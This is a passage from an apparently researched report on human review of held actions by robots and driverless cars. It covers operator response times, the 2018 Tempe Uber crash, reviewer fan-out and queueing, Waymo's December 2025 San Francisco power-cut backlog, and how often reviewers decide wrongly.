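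Field trials with robots have produced much longer times. Mutzenich and colleagues describe trials by Scholtz and colleagues in which remote operators helped partly autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain. When the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, for example because of bumpy ground, the operator took about 29 seconds to gain situation awareness. When the vehicle could not report what was wrong, the operator took 162 seconds on average. These appear to be the trials in *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004), a field study in arid and wooded terrain.

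The difference of more than two minutes strongly supports having the robot report why it stopped. However, problems that a robot cannot identify are probably harder for people too, so a better message might not have removed the whole difference. Cameras and displays have also improved since 2004, so the exact times may not apply to a modern warehouse robot or driverless car. Reviewers would still have to find the problem themselves if the robot's request did not identify it.

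Showing the reviewer more of the scene does not always help. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood driving videos less well when a rear view was added to the front view. In another of her experiments, people choosing how to respond to 360-degree driving videos were faster and more accurate with a headset than with a screen.

People can respond very quickly once they know what to do. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch videos of a self-driving car and press a key when an instruction to change lane or speed appeared. They took 0.59 seconds on average if an earlier cue had named the type of task, and 0.63 seconds if it had not. The more informative cue saved 50 milliseconds, but only 37 when participants had to complete an unrelated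 word task between the cue and the instruction. Participants did not have to judge whether the change was safe, so these times are close to the minimum for a human response and far shorter than a real review would take.

### How drivers retaking control compare

Researchers have studied takeovers most thoroughly in self-driving cars whose drivers must take over when asked. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an average response time of about 3 seconds on real roads, and 5 to 8 seconds for people who had been playing on a tablet.

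A driver taking over from an automated car may respond long before they are driving well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator studies in which people repeatedly took over on a city road. The drivers' steering and speed took 8 to 10 seconds to settle. In the research the paper reviews, cars usually give drivers 3 to 9 seconds' warning. Many drivers would therefore reach the hazard before their driving had settled.

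Gruden and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7. A reviewer under time pressure might likewise answer faster but less well, although the study did not test this.

A remote reviewer starts with less information than a driver. The reviewer usually has no earlier view of the scene and cannot feel the car move, while even a driver who has been reading or playing a game can feel it and may have noticed the traffic. Video also makes distances harder to judge, and any sound is of lower quality. But the reviewer may have data from other vehicles in the fleet, or from sensors that detect more than a driver can.

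Takeover times also don't directly estimate how long a review takes, because a driver has to control a moving car immediately, while a reviewer often has to answer one question about a robot that has already stopped. They do show that even someone already at the controls needs several seconds. For ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites estimates that a safe takeover takes around 20 seconds or more, assuming the person is already in the control room.

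### A wait measured in minutes

Suppose a drone inspecting a roof detects a cable across its route, sends a request for help, and hovers while it waits. Its battery will last for eight more minutes of flight. Flying home takes three minutes, and the operator wants to keep one minute in reserve, so the drone can wait for four minutes.

The table uses Scholtz's times for understanding the scene as a rough guide. The other times are invented.

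| Part of the response time | Drone reports the cable (seconds) | Drone gives no reason (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the request | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 60 | 60 |
| Building situation awareness | 29 | 162 |
| Deciding | 10 | 10 |
| Sending the answer back | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **99.4** | **232.4** |

Both answers arrive in time, but the second leaves less than eight seconds to spare. Waiting two minutes for a reviewer instead of one would make the answer too late if the drone had given no reason, but not if it had reported the cable. Raising the latency to half a second each way would add only 0.6 seconds.

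The drone should fly home after four minutes even if a reviewer is about to answer, because its battery limits how long it can wait. The screen should show the reviewer how much time is left, so that they don't spend the last minute studying a route the drone can no longer use. The four-minute limit also assumes that the drone can hover safely for that long. If wind pushed it toward the cable, it would have to leave sooner.

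The same method works for other robots that can wait safely for a while. For an arm holding a parcel by suction, the limit might be how long the grip lasts, minus the time it takes to put the parcel down. For a stopped car, it might be how long the car can block a lane before it holds up an ambulance, which is much harder to predict than battery life.

### The Tempe crash

The Uber crash in Arizona shows what can happen when a system relies on a person to respond to a hazard within seconds. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

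On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo was testing Uber's driving software in the city of Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car recorded the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
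| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and could no longer steer around her, so it began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
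| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit the woman at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman died.

According to the NTSB's timeline, the summary by Mutzenich and colleagues gets two details wrong. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision, not 1.3, and it never recognized the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

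Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take very hard braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

This was in effect a hold on emergency braking, but the software did not escalate it or alert the operator when the delay began. The alert came only 0.2 seconds before the impact, about a third of the time people in the experiment by Berger and colleagues needed just to press a key.

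The software still did not brake hard after the delay, because Uber had designed it to do so only if hard braking would prevent the collision completely. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have moved. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of the variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. These results assume the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that in the last two seconds, automatic braking could have done much more than a late alert to prevent the collision or reduce its speed.

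The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber's inadequate safety management, including weak oversight of its operators, also contributed.

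An attentive operator might therefore have saved the woman, but only by noticing her without help from the software, which would have been supervision rather than review. Reviewers who answer requests usually aren't watching when the hazard appears, so they would not have had the 2 to 4 seconds that an attentive operator had.

### Why a reviewer cannot handle hazards that last seconds

If the Uber car had sent a request to a remote reviewer as soon as it recognized the emergency, the command to brake would have reached the car after 0.9 seconds, given a latency of 0.15 seconds each way and 0.6 seconds to press a key. This generously assumes that the reviewer was free, was already watching the right video and needed no time to understand the scene. The command would have arrived 0.3 seconds before the impact. Even if the brakes had reached full force instantly, the car would still have hit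 the woman at about 35 mph.

An earlier request would not have solved the problem either. The NTSB estimates that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time. Subtracting the same network delay leaves 3.2 seconds to find a reviewer, who must then understand the scene and decide. Drivers in the studies above took about 8 seconds just to become aware of a developing hazard. The software also had no reason to request permission to brake at that point, because it had not predicted that the woman would enter the car's path.

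However, the changing classifications were a sign that the software could not reliably identify what was in front of the car. A check for this uncertainty could have slowed the car several seconds before the impact without human review. Slowing down would have given both the software and the operator more time, whereas asking a reviewer while the car continued at full speed would have used up the little time there was.

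After the crash, Uber gradually removed the one-second delay and allowed the software to brake hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. This shows that Uber could eventually deal with false alarms without holding back emergency braking. Uber had improved other parts of the software by then, so the delay may still have been necessary in the earlier version.

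Researchers and companies that work on remote operation mostly accept this limit. Colley and colleagues cite a warning by Cummings and colleagues that it would be unsafe to require a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds. They conclude that remote takeover is suitable only for vehicles that are moving slowly or have already pulled over. Gruden and colleagues cite two studies that recommend stopping the car automatically in some cases instead of asking the driver to take over. Waymo and Zoox say in their letters that their vehicles do not depend on remote staff to avoid collisions.

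The limit also applies to robots that move slowly near people. An arm moving at 1 meter per second reaches a hand half a meter away in half a second, before a reviewer could press a key even with no network delay, so the arm has to stop by itself. Once it has stopped, a reviewer can check whether the person has moved away, because waiting for that answer no longer puts the hand at risk.

A robot may need to act before a person answers, even when the answer would be useful. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about a tenth of a second so that they can confirm whether a collision has occurred, but a car that detects one is supposed to pull over whether or not they confirm it.

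## How many robots can one reviewer serve?

How long a robot waits for a reviewer depends on how many robots share that reviewer. Researchers call the number of robots one person can serve without loss of performance the *fan-out*. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. For a robot that holds doubtful actions, neglect time runs from the reviewer's answer to the robot's next hold, and interaction time is how long the reviewer takes to understand the scene, decide and reply.

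A full cycle lasts as long as both times together, but the robot occupies the person only during the interaction. Therefore

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If a robot works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 630 / 30 = 21. Either doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time raises it to 41. Requests that explain the problem clearly enough to halve the interaction time therefore increase fan-out as much as having the robot ask half as often.

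### Why the formula is too optimistic

With 21 robots, the reviewer would have to work every second of the shift. The robots would avoid waiting only if each request arrived exactly when the reviewer finished the previous one. Real requests come at irregular intervals, and some take longer to answer than others. The table shows what happens to the same robots in a standard queueing model, where the time between requests and the time to answer them vary at random around their averages.

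| Robots per reviewer | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before the reviewer starts (seconds) | Robots stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 19 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 71% | 48 | 1.8 |
| 21 | 87% | 95 | 3.6 |

With 21 robots, the reviewer is idle 13 percent of the time, yet the average request waits three times as long as the reviewer takes to answer it. With 16 robots, the average wait is half as long.

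Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied such waits in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, using simulated drones under one operator. They distinguish three reasons a drone may wait: the operator is working out what to do, is dealing with other drones, or has not noticed that the drone needs attention. When they included these waits, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 percent, mostly because of drones whose need for attention went unnoticed. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 percent.

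A robot that stops and sends a request should lose less time to inattention than those drones did, because the alert shows the reviewer where to look, but the other two waits remain.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how many simulated missiles in flight an operator could supervise before becoming overloaded. 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, redirecting them to urgent targets while doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures and had poorer situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops markedly once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

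In the table above, a reviewer reaches that level at 16 robots. This matches the 16 missiles only by coincidence, because the times in the table are invented. The 70 percent limit is still a useful planning rule, and it cuts the fan-out of these robots by about a quarter. But it comes from one military task, and the limit may be higher or lower for a reviewer who answers short, separate questions.

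### A fleet of 3,000 cars

A large company can have all its reviewers share one queue, with the next request going to any reviewer who is free. Suppose 70 reviewers serve 3,000 cars and spend 30 seconds on each request. Each reviewer can then answer 120 requests an hour, for a total of 8,400. The request rates below are also assumed.

| | One request per car per hour | Four requests per car per hour |
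|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of time reviewers are busy | 36% | 100% |
| Requests waiting after ten minutes | Almost none | About 600 |
| Wait for a new request | Almost none | More than four minutes |

If each car sends four requests an hour, 200 arrive every minute and the reviewers answer 140, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. Once it holds 600, a new request waits 600 / 140 = 4.3 minutes. The queue starts to grow when the rate passes 2.8 requests per car per hour.

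The queue would grow more slowly than this in practice, because a stopped car sends no further requests. With that correction, about 400 cars are waiting after ten minutes. The queue levels off at about 830 cars, when the 2,100 cars still driving send requests only as fast as the reviewers can answer them. By then 30 percent of the fleet is stopped, including the 70 cars whose requests are being reviewed, and a new request waits about six minutes.

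A shared queue protects very well against delays caused by chance. If a single reviewer is busy 90 percent of the time, the average request waits four and a half minutes. With 70 equally busy reviewers sharing a queue, the average wait is between one and two seconds, because someone is nearly always about to finish. At one request per car per hour, about 25 reviewers are busy at a time, give or take five, so chance alone would practically never occupy all 70.

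This calculation assumes that cars request help independently of one another. If 500 cars met the same problem at once, the last would wait about three minutes, even if all 70 reviewers had been idle beforehand.

### The San Francisco power cut

Requests with a shared cause overwhelmed Waymo's reviewers on December 20, 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic signals. Waymo's cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that they could cross at a dark signal, then waited for an answer.

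The timeline below combines Waymo's account, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), with the city's, given in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it |
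| About 3:00 PM | Waymo begins returning cars to a depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 PM | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew; one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the removal of its cars |
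| 6:00 to 8:00 PM | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo staff or others had to fetch the rest, 63 cars according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

So most of the cars had not broken down. But the total of 1,593 doesn't measure how many cars waited for a reviewer, because, according to Waymo, it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and by jams from the power cut. It also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, even though a car that sits in an intersection for 90 seconds can block a street.

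The city recorded the effects on other people. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved stopped Waymo cars that blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks these numbers are too low because its staff were busy with the emergency and did not record everything. It also warns that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

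The surge also backed up Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it probably on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A city that wanted a car moved therefore had to wait for the same company that was already failing to answer its cars' requests. There had been a warning six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response.

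### What Waymo's explanation leaves open

Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog of requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked during smaller power cuts. A check that takes reviewers little time with 50 cars can overwhelm them with 800, even if each car sends requests no more often than before.

The published numbers do not fully explain the backlog, though. At 30 seconds each, 70 free reviewers could have confirmed all of that day's 7,000 or so dark-signal crossings in 50 minutes, and the cars requested confirmation for only some of them. Either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or far fewer than 70 reviewers were free, or the system handled the queue badly. Waymo's reviewers were also handling cars in other cities, and the jams probably produced further requests.

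In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests three possible causes, which he labels as speculation. The wireless network may have failed, reviewers may have given advice that the cars then refused to follow, or the company may have lacked a good system for ranking and assigning requests. He says the third problem is common in the industry and can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage would. Waymo's later account supports an overload of requests as a cause but does not rule out that any of the three contributed.

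The backlog also does not explain everything that went wrong. Firefighters had to move a car at the substation more than two and a half hours before the requests surged, and Waymo says its cars were having no notable trouble with dark signals at that time.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first declined to say how many of its cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo released the number of stops, but not the number of cars that had made them. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objected that the company still had not said how many requests the cars sent, how long the answers took or how many cars were stuck at intersections waiting for an answer. The objection is justified, because without those figures nobody outside the company can tell whether it needed more reviewers,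 faster answers or fewer requests.

Other critics focused on management. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings, who led the drone and missile experiments described above, said the event showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, conceded at a city hearing in March 2026 that "we did not perform well" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

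### One decision instead of thousands

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request remote help less often. Staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, and cars inside it get that information directly. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), a Waymo director explains that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal. The company has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking operational problems by urgency.

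Marking a region works well when many requests share a cause. Hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same request, and one well-informed person can settle the part those requests have in common. More reviewers would have helped too, but the company would have had to pay them to sit idle on most days.

But a wrong instruction to a region affects every car in it, whereas a reviewer who wrongly lets one car go endangers only one intersection. The cars also lose a second opinion at intersections that are dangerous for some other reason. How much they lose depends on how often reviewers refused requests, which Waymo did not report in its filing. If reviewers approved almost every request, the confirmations mostly added delay.

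Officials have since responded more with rules and questions than with findings about the cause. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes new state rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, starting July 1, 2026. Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether several cars were involved.

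That report would have left out the more than 96 percent of San Francisco stops that ended with the car driving on. The rules count a stop as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car, or if a person on the scene or a remote driver has to drive it. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes until a reviewer answers, and then drives on, does not count.

San Diego's transit agency had objected to Waymo's request to expand, citing the San Francisco power cut. In May, before deciding on the request, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. They approved the expansion in August. In their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they explain that they could judge only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements, and that another agency is responsible for road safety.

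In other fleets, too, a single event can affect many robots at once. A retailer that changes its packaging can confuse every picking arm in a warehouse on the same morning. Snow can stop all the delivery robots in a city, and a faulty software update can stop them everywhere. A company that staffs for the average day will have too few reviewers in these cases, so it needs a way to answer many robots at once or to bring them to a safe state without an answer.

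### What the staffing figures show

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in the Philippines and half in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The 70 include the team that deals with collisions and the police, and not every car is on the road at every hour, so the number of moving cars per available agent is uncertain. At the hearing in March, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation.

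A ratio of one to 43 does not show how busy the agents are. That also depends on how often the cars send requests, which all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's other figures allow only a rough upper limit. Its cars provide about 400,000 rides and drive about four million miles a week. If 70 agents worked without pause and took 30 seconds per request, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, which is 3.5 per ride, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, but it could be half of this limit or a hundredth of it.

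Agents who are busy half the time can absorb only a small surge in work, while agents who are busy 1 percent of the time can absorb a large one. The senator's office wants the rates because they would show how autonomous the cars are, but they matter at least as much for judging whether the company could cope with the next power cut.

Cruise, which has since given up its robotaxi service, disclosed more. In November 2023 it told CNBC that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, or once every four to five miles, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Olsen and Goodrich's formula gives a fan-out of 25 to 50 at those rates. Cruise therefore assigned each assistant fewer cars than the theoretical limit, and its assistants would have been busy between 30 and 80 percent of the time.

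Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports figures from Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin delivery robots in Seoul. After two years of service, people intervened about one-eighth as often per delivery as at the start, and one operator could supervise more than 20 robots instead of two or three.

Fewer interventions explain only part of that improvement. If the time between interventions grew eightfold and each took as long as before, a fan-out of two or three would rise to between 9 and 17. The rest may come from shorter interventions or from cautious staffing in the early days. The robots covered 99.2 percent of their distance without help, but that figure doesn't measure a reviewer's workload, which depends on time. A robot that waits two minutes for help at a crosswalk takes attention but adds no distance.

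The same distinction matters for Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 sidewalk robots in the United States. Rojas reports that new navigation software cut interventions by a third in its early rollout and made the robots more than 50 percent faster in difficult, crowded places. If interventions fell by a third per hour, one supervisor can serve about 50 percent more robots. If they fell by a third per mile, the extra speed cancels the gain in crowded places, because the robots reach the next problem sooner. Both the Seoul and the Serve figures come from the companies themselves.

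Fan-out for warehouse arms can be estimated from the six seconds per intervention that Erik Nieves of Plus One gave, though the request rates here are assumed. An arm that makes 25 picks a minute and needs help with one pick in 100 sends a request about every four minutes, which gives a fan-out of 41. If it needs help with one pick in 20, the fan-out drops to 9. Queues also cut output quickly, since an arm that waits one minute for a free crew chief falls 25 parcels behind.

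### Spending a fixed budget of attention

When a fleet has more doubtful actions than its reviewers can handle, it has to choose which ones to send. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe in a paper of the same name, starts from the amount of help that the designer is willing to provide. DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation", a way of training a robot in which a person's corrections become new training examples. ThriftyDAgger works as follows:

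1. Train several copies of the robot's policy on slightly different selections of a person's demonstrations.
2. During a task, compare what the copies would do. If they disagree strongly, the situation is probably new to the robot.
3. Use a separate network to estimate the robot's chance of finishing the task from its current position. If the chance is low, the situation is risky.
4. Ask for help when the situation is new enough or risky enough. The software sets both cutoffs from recent experience, so that the robot asks about as often as the budget allows.
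5. Let the person control the robot until it would make similar choices itself and the risk has fallen. Then add the person's actions to the training data.

In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's game results by 58 percent and the robots' performance by 80 percent.

With KnowNo, described earlier, the designer sets the failure rate, and that determines how many questions the robot asks. ThriftyDAgger does the reverse, fixing the amount of help and letting the failure rate vary. Fixing the amount of help keeps reviewers from being swamped, but on a bad day the cutoffs may rise until the robot stops asking about actions it would have held the day before. A help budget is therefore reasonable when a failure means a dropped parcel, but dangerous for actions that could injure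 someone, which should stay on hold however long the queue is.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to many robots and several people. It gives every robot a priority score at each moment and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. Its best version gives top priority to robots that are stuck and need a reset, then to those in unfamiliar situations, then to those likely to fail.

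To compare such methods, they introduce a measure called *return on human effort*. In simplified form, it is

total reward earned by the fleet / (1 + total human time spent helping).

The 1 prevents a division by zero when nobody helps, and the full version also adjusts for the numbers of robots and people. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, Fleet-DAgger achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the methods it was compared with. Trained software stood in for the supervisors, so the result shows the value of good assignment but doesn't account for people being slow, tired or mistaken. A smaller experiment used four real robot arms and two people helping remotely.

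The measure can favor a fleet that requests too little help. Suppose one fleet finishes 1,000 tasks with ten hours of help, and another finishes 900 with three hours. Leaving out the 1, their returns are 100 and 300 tasks per hour of help. The second fleet scores three times as high, although it failed at 100 more tasks. Whether it is better depends on how serious those failures were, so the reward has to count finished work and subtract for damage and injuries.

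### Learning to ask less

A reviewer's answer is more useful if it also prevents later requests. In a fleet that shares one policy, a correction to one robot can teach all of them, and 1,000 robots will encounter a rare problem much sooner than one would.

People do not always give the same answer, however. If some reviewers steer around a box on the left and others on the right, a policy that averages their corrections may drive into the box. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained a policy that can represent several good answers to one situation. In a physical block-pushing task, its return on human effort was 4.5 times that of the alternatives.

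The rule for when a robot asks for help has to change along with its policy, or the robot will keep asking about things it has already learned. Sirius-Fleet, from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), predicts what the robot's camera would see after its next actions and asks for help if the prediction looks abnormal. As the robot improves, the software adjusts what counts as abnormal, so requests become rarer. The companies' figures from 2026, such as the eightfold drop in Seoul and the one-third cut at Serve, fit this pattern, but they do not separate the effect of reviewers' answers from that of better sensors, maps and software.

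Reviewers' work falls more slowly than the number of requests, because a fleet learns the easy cases first. Suppose reviewers receive 90 easy requests that take 10 seconds each and 10 hard ones that take two minutes each. If the robots learn to handle 80 of the easy ones, requests fall by 80 percent but the reviewers' work falls by only 38 percent, because the average request now takes 65 seconds instead of 21. If the company also cut its review staff by 80 percent, unanswered requests would soon build up.

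Learning from reviewers' answers also helps least with the most important surges. A fleet gets thousands of answers about double-parked trucks but very few about a city without traffic signals, and hundreds of its cars have already had to wait by the time it has enough of those to learn from. Waymo gave its staff a way to tell the cars about the next power cut, rather than leaving the fleet to learn about power cuts from reviewers' answers.

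## How often do reviewers decide wrongly, and why?

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it. No crash occurred.

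This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

The car's hold was correct, and by answering "No" the agent wrongly approved the action. The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave that answer, but its account weakens two suspicions raised by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office asked whether the agent lacked a US driver's license, but the Waymo agents it found working without one are overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. The office also suspected that a slow connection had given the agent an outdated view. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so an old image could explain the answer only if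 it dated from before the bus extended them.

The signals may also have been hard to see on the agent's screen, or the agent may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. The question's wording may have contributed too, because a "No" could mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its signals are off.

### Why the car did not reject the answer

The companies in the Markey inquiry said their vehicles check advice before acting on it, but their assurances mostly concern paths and obstacles. Waymo, for example, wrote that its software is "designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe" and that it tests this before every software release. The car in Austin asked for a fact rather than a path. If the lane was clear, an obstacle check would not have caught the mistake, because passing was illegal and dangerous only if the bus's signals were on.

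As explained earlier, a car that asks because it cannot tell is also badly placed to check the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car puts the chance that the signals are on at 50 percent. Reviewers answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is

0.50 × 0.05 / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 5 percent.

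If the car's initial estimate had been a 90 percent chance that the signals were on, the chance after a "No" would still be 32 percent, and the car would have good reason to stay where it was. But with an estimate that high, it would have had much less reason to ask. The car is therefore least able to catch a wrong answer when it most needs help.

Even a 5 percent chance of error is too high for passing a bus that may be loading children, so one person's "No" should not be enough to let the car move.

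There was another reason to doubt the car's own judgment. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) reports that Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo says it had fixed this in every affected car by mid-November 2025, about eight weeks before the Austin incident. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix. NHTSA is investigating whether the fix was adequate.

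Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Neither article gives the number of incidents that involved a remote agent, so the incidents as a whole are not evidence of how often reviewers are wrong.

### Why error rates are hard to find

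Senator Markey asked the companies to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had had none, Waymo withheld the information as confidential, and Tesla did not address the question. Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice. May Mobility pointed to federal crash reports, but an incident like the one in Austin would not normally appear there because there was no crash.

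Like a miss, a wrong approval is usually discovered only if something else records it. The Austin bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and Koopman attributes the large number of reports from Austin mainly to such cameras. On an ordinary street, a car that wrongly passes a bus and hits nothing may leave no public record.

Most of the robot experiments described so far do not measure reviewer error either, because they replaced the reviewer with a script or assumed that people answer correctly. The best evidence comes from other kinds of work, and it shows that error rates depend heavily on the task and on how many of the holds are false.

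### What small error rates do to 1,000 holds

Suppose a robot fleet sends a reviewer 1,000 held actions, 50 of them unsafe. If the reviewer blocks 80 percent of the unsafe actions and 5 percent of the safe ones, 10 unsafe actions go ahead (50 × 0.20) and about 48 safe ones are wrongly blocked (950 × 0.05).

The table shows what happens if the same 50 unsafe actions arrive with fewer or more false holds.

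| | 200 holds | 1,000 holds | 5,000 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| False holds | 150 | 950 | 4,950 |
| Unsafe actions approved | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe actions refused | 8 | 48 | 248 |
| Share of refusals that are mistaken | 16% | 54% | 86% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Same share for a reviewer who approves everything | 75% | 95% | 99% |

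Over 1,000 holds, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right slightly more often than the careful reviewer, but lets through all 50 unsafe actions, while the careful reviewer lets through 10. A company that scored reviewers on overall correctness would therefore reward the one who doesn't look. Companies need to measure wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately.

It also has to decide how many wrong refusals are worth accepting to prevent one wrong approval. Wrongly refusing forty-eight parcel picks does little harm if the arm can pick something else. Leaving forty-eight cars in a traffic lane when they could have moved is worse, though probably not as bad as letting ten cars pass school buses that are loading.

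### Habitual approval

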